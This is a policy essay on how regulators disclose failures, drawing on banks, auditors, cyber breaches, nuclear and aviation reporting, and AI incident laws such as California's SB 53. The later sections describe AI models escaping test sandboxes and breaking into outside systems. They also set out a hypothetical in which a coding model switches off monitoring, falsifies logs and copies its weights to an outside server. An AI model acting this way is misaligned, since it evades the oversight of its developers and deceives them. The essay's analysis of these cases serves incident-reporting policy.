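Depositors reacted to the published orders. At banks under public orders, total deposits fell by 3.2% to 7% compared with banks that had received secret orders, depending on the matching method. Compared with similar banks that had no order, uninsured deposits fell by 24.9% and insured deposits by 15%. The larger fall in uninsured deposits fits a fear of bank failure, since uninsured depositors had more to lose.

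The banks' reported capital ratios also rose by about one percentage point relative to those of similar banks without orders, and the reported quality of their loans improved.

Yet in the July 2020 version of the study, banks with public orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks with secret ones, and failed nearly nine months sooner. The abstract of the published version, *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), also reports that banks failed sooner, but it gives no percentages and doesn't mention whether failure became more likely. The way the researchers found secret orders may have exaggerated the difference. A bank that received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would have had no termination notice after 1989, so the secret group probably contains too many survivors. The archive orders may have reduced this bias.

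Faster failure isn't necessarily bad. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses differences in how strict supervisors were during the global financial crisis, and finds that stricter supervision made banks more likely to close and close faster. This reduced the cost to the deposit insurer but also reduced lending. Closing a bank early probably saved money if it was going to fail anyway, but publicity did harm where frightened depositors brought down a bank that could have recovered. The US results don't show how often each happened.

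Technology companies face less danger of this kind, because bad publicity can drive away a chatbot's users but can't cause a run on deposits.

### Letters from the SEC

A second comparison is the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, whose staff review companies' financial reports and send them letters with questions. According to *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators’ Effort* (2024), the SEC began publishing this correspondence for reports filed after August 1, 2004. Until then, outsiders had to file freedom-of-information requests to see it.

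Researchers disagree about whether the SEC sent more or fewer letters after it began publishing them. Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* describes a study in which the SEC sent more letters and aimed them better at companies that later had to correct their accounts. But a study by Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, summarized by freewritings.law (2019), found that the numbers of letters and comments fell. They attributed the fall to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened financial reporting at around the same time. They also found that companies improved their reports more after a public letter than after one available only on request.

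Publicity doesn't keep enforcement up indefinitely, either. The 1989 rule still applies to banks, but the Federal Reserve's enforcement actions recently fell from 81 to 42 and the FDIC's from 168 to 126, according to Brookings Institution counts reported by Banking Dive. Silicon Valley Bank, which the Fed supervised, collapsed during that period, in 2023.

In *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement*, Hutton (2020) found that shareholders' lawsuits and the SEC's letters increasingly targeted the same companies, partly because plaintiffs could now read what the SEC had asked. Nuisance suits became less common, which is good for companies that had done nothing wrong, but a company with a real problem had more reason to worry that the SEC's public questions would lead to a lawsuit.

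### Investigations without a written report

That worry can affect how a company investigates its own failures. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) draws on 69 interviews that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. They found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved law firms. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, then asked all the participants to check a summary of the findings. Such interviews are good evidence of how a practice works but not of how common it is.

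In a US civil lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Two important exceptions are attorney-client privilege, which protects communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. A company that has been hacked therefore often calls a lawyer first and has the lawyer hire the forensic investigators, so that their findings are more likely to be protected.

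Courts don't always accept this. In 2020 a federal court ruled that the investigators' report on a breach at the bank Capital One was not protected, partly because the bank had shared it with its board and dozens of technical employees. More recent rulings have made such documents harder to protect, according to *Privilege Under Pressure*, an update from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Many lawyers have responded by telling investigators not to write a final report, so that nobody can demand it. Of the 23 lawyers interviewed, about half normally did this, and none always encouraged a report. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and no more than 25% afterwards. An investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups."

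Lawyers especially dislike written recommendations. One worried that investigators would list nine fixes, the client would make three, and one of the other six could have prevented the next breach. Investigators therefore often give their advice aloud, to a small group. The company's security staff may hear it secondhand, and they have no written copy to consult a year later or to show senior managers when asking for money.

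The investigation can suffer too. Some lawyers prefer to hire investigators who have never worked for the company, because a court is then more likely to see their work as legal support. These investigators have to learn how the network is set up while the attackers may still be inside it.

The worst failures are the least likely to be written up. Several lawyers said they avoided written reports when a company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. The written record is therefore biased toward companies that had protected themselves fairly well, and other firms can probably learn less from those companies' failures.

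Regulators often get only a phone call, and one regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that he seldom asked for a report because companies usually hadn't written one. Lawyers shared more with regulators that had more power. A state insurance regulator that could revoke an insurer's license usually got what it asked for. Many lawyers saw little point in cooperating with the FTC, which they believed would either lack the staff to bring a case or punish the company no matter how much it had helped.

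Security tests done before a breach rarely qualify for legal protection, but most interviewees thought fear of lawsuits didn't stop companies from running them, because the tests were so useful. Lawyers mainly toned down the language. Schwarcz and colleagues also suspect that lawyers exaggerate the risk of a lawsuit after a breach, since most cyberattacks never lead to one and specialist law firms make money from the fear.

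### Protecting the investigation and requiring the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for everything a company produces while responding to a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer is involved. The company would keep the protection even after sharing the material with regulators or insurers. The privilege wouldn't cover documents from before the attack, so plaintiffs could still find out whether the company had ignored earlier warnings.

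In return, the company would have to publish a standard set of facts about the breach. The researchers also suggest limiting the use of a company's response as evidence against it in court. US courts already have a similar rule for physical accidents. A plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the owner was at fault.

In the payment card industry, a firm requirement can produce written findings. When card data is exposed, the industry's rules require a certified investigator to examine the breach and share the results with its standards council. But after its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran a second investigation under its lawyers' supervision, and a court let it keep that one private.

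The proposal would probably have a similar result. Other companies would get the required facts, while the frank analysis would stay with the breached company, its insurer and its regulator. Competitors would miss some of the best lessons, but there would be a written record of them.

### More cases with less in each

Together, the studies of banks and cyberattacks suggest that publication can increase the number of cases while reducing the information in each. Neither study measured both effects. Bank examiners work inside the bank, so they depend less than most regulators on what a company chooses to write. The hacked companies mainly feared plaintiffs rather than a regulator's published orders, although Hutton's results suggest that published material can help plaintiffs.

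A regulator that brings n times as many cases, each with a share s of the former detail, learns more in total only if n × s is greater than 1. With 40% more cases and 30% less detail in each, it would learn slightly less than before (1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98). Competitors learn nothing from an order that stays secret, so even a public order with little detail is an improvement for them, unless the regulator had been circulating good anonymized summaries, as in the earlier comparison of candor and learning.

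### Conditions at AI companies

Nobody has done a similar study of AI developers, but the interviews suggest which of them are most likely to keep thin records.

Pending lawsuits probably matter most. A chatbot company that families are suing has an obvious reason not to write a memo on why a safeguard failed. An open investigation can have the same effect. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly cover documents on security incidents, so staff at both companies know that an agency may read what they write about future incidents.

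**A public share listing** exposes a firm to lawsuits from shareholders when bad news lowers its share price. It also brings more scrutiny from outside auditors, who often ask for reports on breaches. Some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that these requests were a reason not to produce a report. Investors can still sue a privately held developer, but it has no public share price that a published finding could lower.

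Incidents that hurt nobody are safer to write about. One lawyer said he would ask for a full report only when a breach had affected no one, because there was little risk that anyone would demand to see it. An AI developer may therefore document a near miss more thoroughly than a fatal accident. Research on struggling banks suggests that near misses can be very useful to other companies, but the developer would have to share them.

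**Automatic records** limit how much a company can leave unwritten. A developer that logs its model's conversations and actions has a detailed account of what happened before any lawyer is involved, and under US law, telling facts to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged. But logs show what a model did more reliably than why it did it. Engineers have to work out the cause, and a cautious lawyer would tell them not to write that analysis down.

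**The regulator's power** can have the opposite effect. An agency that can keep a model off the market has much more leverage than one that can only threaten a lawsuit years later. It could also require a written explanation of the cause of a failure, so that the company's lawyers couldn't simply reply that no such explanation existed.

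## Arrangements between full secrecy and full publication

A regulator that has a written explanation of a failure must decide who may read it. Several industries have adopted arrangements between full secrecy and full publication, some of which have run for decades.

### Publishing only what a firm fails to fix

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US public companies. Its inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits and its quality control, meaning the training, supervision and culture that should make all its audits reliable. Part I of an inspection report covers faults in particular audits, and the PCAOB publishes it without naming the clients. Part II covers quality control and starts out secret.

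Section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes publication conditional by barring the PCAOB from publishing any quality control criticism that the firm addresses to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains how the board decides. The firm submits evidence of its changes. Staff check whether each change is real, fits the criticism, is well designed, was put into practice in time, and works or probably will. The board rules on each criticism separately. A firm that loses can ask the SEC to review the ruling, and unless the SEC overturns it, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

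A firm can pass if it has suitable steps under way and is making "reasonable progress", so a criticism can stay secret even if the firm hasn't solved the problem.

The secrecy can also last much longer than a year. In October 2011 the PCAOB published Part II of a report on Deloitte, the first time it had done this to a major firm. The report dated from 2008 and covered audits from 2007 (Cooley, *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*). The PCAOB blamed some of the faults on "a Firm culture that allows, or tolerates" too little critical analysis, as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011). Other audit firms were therefore reading about four-year-old weaknesses that Deloitte might have since corrected. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* cautions that publication reflects only what a firm did in the first 12 months.

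One of the criticisms concerned how Deloitte audited income taxes. Drake, Goldman and Lusch (2016) found in *Do Income Tax-Related Deficiencies in Publicly Disclosed PCAOB Part II Reports* that Deloitte's clients began recording larger reserves against tax savings they might never receive. In later years their figures looked much like those of other large auditors' clients. This is fairly good evidence that Deloitte changed its audits, not only its manuals. But Drake and colleagues place the change after Deloitte had failed to satisfy the board, so the threat of publication did not produce an adequate fix in time. Inspectors also returned every year, and their private pressure may have mattered as much as the publicity.

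*Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* (Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich, 2018) found no sign that clients react when Part II comes out, although the threat of publication should work mainly through fear of losing clients. Audit firms with management problems lost market share earlier, between the end of the 12 months and publication, apparently because clients already knew. Audit firms may tell their clients' audit committees about secret findings, and a large client can ask for them, but investors and competing audit firms can't.

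Some firms respond to the pressure without improving. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 published reports and found that the number of deficiencies in them affected whether small audit firms gave up their PCAOB registration. Other firms may only pretend to fix their problems. In March 2025 the PCAOB (2025) fined PwC Singapore $1.5 million because staff had disguised how often colleagues failed to report their own financial interests properly. The firm had twice given the PCAOB understated failure rates as part of its efforts to resolve earlier findings.

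The main drawback for other firms is that successful remedies stay secret. Those firms can read about a weakness that a competitor left alone, but not about one that it fixed or how it did so. The research on struggling banks suggests that the secret cases may be the more useful ones.

### The auditors' improved scores

Part I raises a different puzzle, which is why the reported results have improved so quickly. An audit firm's performance is usually measured by the share of its inspected audits in which it lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. Across the four largest US firms, that share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

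George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the firms improved so much in a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at one in 14,000. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget in the meantime. Kramer also noticed that the dates on the four reports spanned nine weeks, while the previous year's reports all had the same date. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings, but admits this is speculation, because the law keeps that part of the process secret.

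Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5%, and the firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Other firms' results, reported in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), don't fit either explanation neatly.

| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
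|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected less often | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Small firms improved a great deal, although they did not have a billion dollars to spend and have much less political influence than the largest four. More lenient inspections could explain why both groups improved, but then the foreign members of the global networks should have improved too. Changes in which audits the inspectors picked might also have contributed, since the PCAOB (2026) selects some at random and others for their risk. In October 2026 the board's chairman said it was still working out the causes.

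This doubt applies even more to conditional publication, because outsiders never see the criticisms that the board decides a firm has fixed. If a regulator used the same arrangement for AI developers, outsiders could not tell whether the industry had fixed everything or the regulator had been lenient. The new PCAOB board plans to focus more on firms' quality control systems and less on individual audits. Unless the law changes, more of what inspectors find could then start out secret.

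### How security researchers use deadlines

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, people who find security flaws in other companies' software also report them privately and give the company time to fix them before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to release a patch. If a company meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days for users to install the patch and then publishes the technical details. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway.

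Other developers therefore learn about the flaw whether or not the company fixed it, and they usually learn the remedy too. Publication also seems to speed up repairs. In 2010, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a flaw was public, the chance that the software's maker would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Project Zero reported that in 2021 companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found, down from about 80 three years earlier, though companies were probably getting faster at patching anyway.

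Coordination gets harder when one flaw affects many companies. Researchers told Intel in June 2017 about the processor flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, and a group of large technology companies worked on them in secret until January 2018. Some smaller operating-system projects and the US government's cybersecurity team learned of the flaws only when they became public.

AI developers could face a similar problem, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards sometimes works on others. They may also lack a complete fix after 90 days, since training a model to resist one such prompt can leave close variants working. A fixed disclosure deadline would then help attackers more than other developers.

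### Lessons without names

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has published *Supervisory Highlights* since 2012. The bureau's examiners visit banks and other lenders and write a confidential report on each. The bureau then publishes selected findings without naming the lenders, and includes the rule each lender broke and what the lender had to do in response.

An edition from January 2025 described examinations of lenders that used machine learning to score credit applicants, in some cases with more than 1,000 input variables. Some scoring models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. The bureau's data scientists used openly available tools to find alternative models that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting repayment about as well. The bureau told the lenders to look for such alternatives themselves. Another lender could run the same search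 without knowing whose models the examiners had tested, and would learn more from this account than from many of the FTC's named orders.

It is unclear whether lenders do this. The earlier comparison of candor and learning used an invented figure for how much of each lesson such summaries pass on, and nobody seems to have measured the actual amount. *Supervisory Highlights* also depends on examinations, and in April 2025 the bureau's new leadership told staff to halve the number of examinations.

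In February 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, proposed to announce investigations, and usually name the firm, whenever it judged that this was in the public interest. Until then it had done so only in exceptional circumstances. Firms, industry groups and politicians objected that a firm could suffer badly from an investigation that found nothing, and most of the FCA's investigations did end without action. The FCA offered firms more warning and promised to consider the harm to them, but in March 2025 it gave up and kept the exceptional-circumstances test for regulated firms.

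The authority kept a plan to publish more about the issues it is investigating without naming the firms. It already did something similar in *Market Watch*, a newsletter that describes failings it has seen in how firms detect insider trading and other market abuse. Publishing early without names can warn other firms years before a case ends and avoids most of the unfairness that critics complained about. But an early account is less reliable, since the investigators may turn out to be wrong.

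Anonymized publication probably does little to deter companies, and to learn from it, readers need to know what kind of company was involved so they can judge whether a lesson applies to them. A regulator can describe one of thousands of lenders in this way without identifying it. But there are only half a dozen leading AI developers, so a few details about the product would identify the company. This is a problem for any anonymized summary of their incidents, including those that California plans to publish.

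### Nuclear operators and pilots

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and they recovered. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wrote memos urging better instructions for operators, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same designer. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

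US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Companies send it reports of equipment failures and near misses, and it shares the lessons with all of them. Its teams, which include staff from competing plants, also inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The public doesn't see the grades or the inspection reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold reports that INPO had voluntarily given it, because companies might otherwise stop being frank.

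The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine anyone, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. Chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Executives also have reason to care about each other's plants, since another meltdown anywhere could shut down the whole industry. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

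Rees also shows that embarrassment wasn't always enough. INPO criticized Philadelphia Electric's management of the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when it was backed by a regulator with real power.

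Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. It is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every US operator joined INPO, which left no comparison group. INPO's inspections also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid.

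Aviation's best-known confidential reporting system was also set up after a missed warning. In December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA took over running the program a year later. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now submit around 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes anything that would identify the person reporting, sends out alerts about urgent hazards and puts many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. The FAA agrees not to penalize someone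 who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, with exceptions for accidents, crimes and people who have broken the rules recently.

NASA's program shows that legal protection and a trusted host can persuade people to report. It is harder to show that the reports prevent accidents, because voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs. Collecting warnings also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data on more than 15,000 earlier cases, over about three years, in which a helicopter and a commercial plane had come close to each other there.

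### The FDA's hidden reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a confidential system that lacked most of the features that made the others useful. Manufacturers of medical devices normally have to report malfunctions and injuries to a public database. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some of them send periodic summaries of well-known problems to an internal database instead, mainly to reduce paperwork.

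Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries and malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought staplers much safer than they were. A former head of the FDA said he hadn't known about the program. The agency closed it within months, released data on 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999 and later tightened its rules for staplers.

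Manufacturers had no need to fear publicity, and they sent the program plenty of candid reports. But hospitals and competing manufacturers learned nothing from them, and hardly anyone outside the agency could ask why it hadn't acted. A partly public database can do more harm than a secret one if readers think it is complete.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a confidential channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons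 or hacking. Members may use what they receive only for purposes such as testing models and improving safeguards.

Little is known about what Frontier Model Forum members have shared under their information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It also reports that the Forum used shared information to prepare guidance on prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies but gives no example. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found it unclear how members were using the agreement. The agreement's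 full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces it.

Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy the abilities of US models by collecting their output. All three companies lose money from this copying, so their cooperation is partly commercial and is weak evidence of whether one of them would tell the others about an embarrassing failure.

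An opportunity to do that arose in 2026, after models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each broken into outside computer systems during tests designed by the same contractor, Irregular. The contractor blamed the same fault in the test environment each time. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that it wouldn't say whether other clients had been affected. All three developers belong to the forum, and a warning from the first to notice could have helped the others, but there is no public record of whether anyone sent one. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers a contractor's faulty test setup.

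| | INPO | Reports to NASA | FDA's hidden database | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the lessons | Every US nuclear operator | Anyone, without names | FDA staff | Six member companies |
| Protection for those who report | Confidential reports, backed by a court ruling | No FAA penalty for most unintentional violations | No entry in the public database | Confidentiality under the agreement |
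| Who runs it | An industry body with its own inspectors | An agency that can't punish pilots | The regulator | An industry body |
| Pressure to act on the lessons | Grades, insurance premiums and the NRC | Some, from the FAA and airlines | Only from the FDA | None that outsiders can see |

The forum argues that sharing information with other members shouldn't trigger a duty to report it to the government, because companies would then share less. That is plausible, and NASA's experience supports it. But the FAA still supervises pilots who report to NASA, and the NRC regulated the plants that INPO oversaw. Without a separate duty to report serious incidents, a developer could tell its competitors about a dangerous failure without telling the authorities. The forum accepts that such duties can be appropriate, but wants them narrowly defined.

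### Independent investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and selected accidents on roads, railways and water. The companies involved supply documents and staff to help establish the facts. The board then publishes almost all the evidence, along with the probable cause and its recommendations. It can't fine anyone or write rules, and its conclusions aren't admissible in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute the wording of its reports.

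In March 2018 a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its findings 20 months later. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross its path. It also wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Any other company could test its own software for these faults, which the NTSB had traced to weak safety management at Uber. Quinn Emanuel's published report on Cruise was nearly as informative and came out much sooner, but Cruise chose and paid the lawyers.

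The NTSB publishes the replies to its recommendations and marks the ones it considers unacceptable, so outsiders can follow what happens to each recommendation. This probably helps explain why most of the recommendations lead to some action. The study of freight railroads is better evidence for the design than the airline studies are.

The US government tried to copy the NTSB for cyberattacks with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and brought together officials and company security experts. Its most important report, in April 2024, concerned Chinese hackers who had used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior US officials' email. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had also published a theory about how the hackers got the key, and after deciding it was probably wrong, left it uncorrected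 for months until the board had asked about it repeatedly. The company later told employees to put security ahead of new features and tied part of executives' pay to security.

However, the board couldn't compel anyone to testify, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. It was also easy to get rid of because a presidential order had created it, whereas the NTSB exists by law. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies. To avoid this, an AI incident board would need to be established by law. It would also need the power to demand logs and documents.

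### What happened to heart patients

Heart surgery offers a rare chance to compare publishing results, sharing them privately and doing neither. In 1990 New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass operations, and surgeons' own results became public the next year after the newspaper Newsday sued for them. Between 1989 and 1992 the death rate, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Supporters of publication have cited this drop ever since.

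Hospitals in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont chose to share their results privately. Surgical teams visited each other's operating rooms, compared their methods and took training in how to improve them. In 1996, Gerald O'Connor and colleagues reported 24% fewer deaths than expected, a result that supporters of confidential sharing have cited.

Massachusetts had no statewide program of either kind. William Ghali and colleagues checked its records in 1997 and found that deaths had fallen by an amount comparable to the drop in the other two places. Surgeons everywhere were getting better at the operation, which probably explains some of the improvement credited to both programs.

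The result depends on what New York is compared with, though. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that deaths among older bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, against 19% nationwide. If New York had followed the national trend, 81 patients would have died for every 100 who died before, but only 67 did. On those figures, New York's program could have prevented about a sixth of those 81 deaths. That would still be a considerable achievement, but the reduction is much smaller than the famous 41%.

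Publication may also have done harm that death rates among surgical patients don't measure. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led surgeons to operate more on healthier patients, while sicker patients ended up worse off. A developer that had to publish its models' failure rates might similarly withdraw the models from difficult uses, such as medical advice, which some people can't get elsewhere.

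A fall in failures after a new arrangement begins is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement caused it. This applies to the nuclear industry's emergency shutdowns and Project Zero's faster patches, and it will apply to AI. Developers' safeguards may well improve over the next few years whatever regulators publish, and both the Frontier Model Forum and advocates of full publication will be able to cite the improvement as support for their approach.

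## What AI laws disclose about frontier-model incidents

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain dangerous incidents to the authorities, but none requires the authorities to publish the individual reports. Other developers that want to learn from an incident have to rely on later summaries, audits and enforcement cases, or on what the developer that reported it chooses to disclose.

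Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at a large US developer discovers that an unreleased model the company uses to write software has switched off a monitoring program and falsified the logs to hide it. The model has also copied its weights to a rented server outside the company. Engineers delete the copy two days later, and nobody is hurt. A competitor uses a similar model for the same work and would benefit from knowing what happened.

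### Whether the incident counts

The three state laws cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They also share a definition of a "critical safety incident", as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. It includes four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
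- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

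Copying the weights is therefore not reportable in itself, because nobody was hurt. Only the fourth category could apply. The falsified logs look like deception, and this did not happen during a test for deception. But the company's lawyers could argue that two days on a rented server did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether it has to report, even though reports are meant to produce that kind of information.

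In August 2026 an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that an attack by OpenAI's models on another company "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exemption for safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, since OpenAI had not designed its test to elicit a real attack. They think the catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet.

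The rest of the example assumes that the company decides the incident counts.

### California

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the company must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, by March 16. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

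The reporting form requires little information. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The company doesn't have to identify the cause or describe a fix, and it can choose whether to update the report later. It could comply in a few sentences even if its lawyers had told investigators to write nothing down.

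The office must review the report. The office or the attorney general may then send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even these officials may receive a redacted copy. Nobody can get the report through a public records request, and the reporting section has no procedure for warning other developers.

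Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential portal they use to submit both these summaries and incident reports. In the example, the summary might explain more about the danger than the incident report, but the passage that lets officials share incident reports doesn't mention the summaries.

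The competitor's first official information would come from the office's annual report. The law requires one every January 1, starting in 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents the office has reviewed since the previous report. An incident from March 2027 should appear in January 2028, ten months after the engineer discovered it. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

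The developer could reveal the incident sooner. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It doesn't have to describe the incident, but it would take a legal risk by claiming that its monitoring had always worked.

California could also stop receiving the reports. The office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, and a developer that follows it is treated as complying with California's. The federal rule need not require developers to send anything to the state. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send it copies.

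### How much anonymity can hide

Anonymizing a summary does little to hide which developer it describes when there are so few leading developers, and Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers registered there.

Suppose the list names eight companies, and the annual report mentions an unreleased model that wrote software and copied its weights to a rented server. Press coverage might show that only three of the eight were using such a model at the time. An outsider who guesses at random among the three has a one-in-three chance of being right. Each of the two innocent companies can also rule itself out, so its chance is one in two. If only two companies fit the description, the innocent one knows that the other had the incident.

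Aggregation doesn't protect confidentiality if there is only one incident to report. Statistical agencies usually handle this by withholding small numbers. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't release counts of one to ten patients. Under the same rule, California would need 11 similar incidents before it could report a number, and developers would hopefully have fixed the problem long before then.

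The office therefore has to choose between a vague summary that protects the company and a detailed one that others can use. The competitor would learn almost nothing from a count of "loss of monitoring" incidents. If the office explained that the model could edit the logs because it had the same permissions as the engineers, the competitor could check its own permissions that day. That detail might be safe to publish, because it probably applies to several companies. The office could leave out the date and the server, which help identify the company and are less useful to others.

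Poor anonymity can also lead journalists to blame the wrong developer, which may then have trouble clearing its name without revealing how it uses its unreleased models.

### Reports and enforcement in California so far

The number of reports California has received is not public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have had no reportable incidents, decided that their incidents fall below the threshold, or failed to report ones that meet it.

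Lawmakers don't seem to know either. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, had no incident report on file that month, but the first was not due until January 1, 2027. A first report with no incidents would be weak evidence that the models were safe, given what the threshold excludes.

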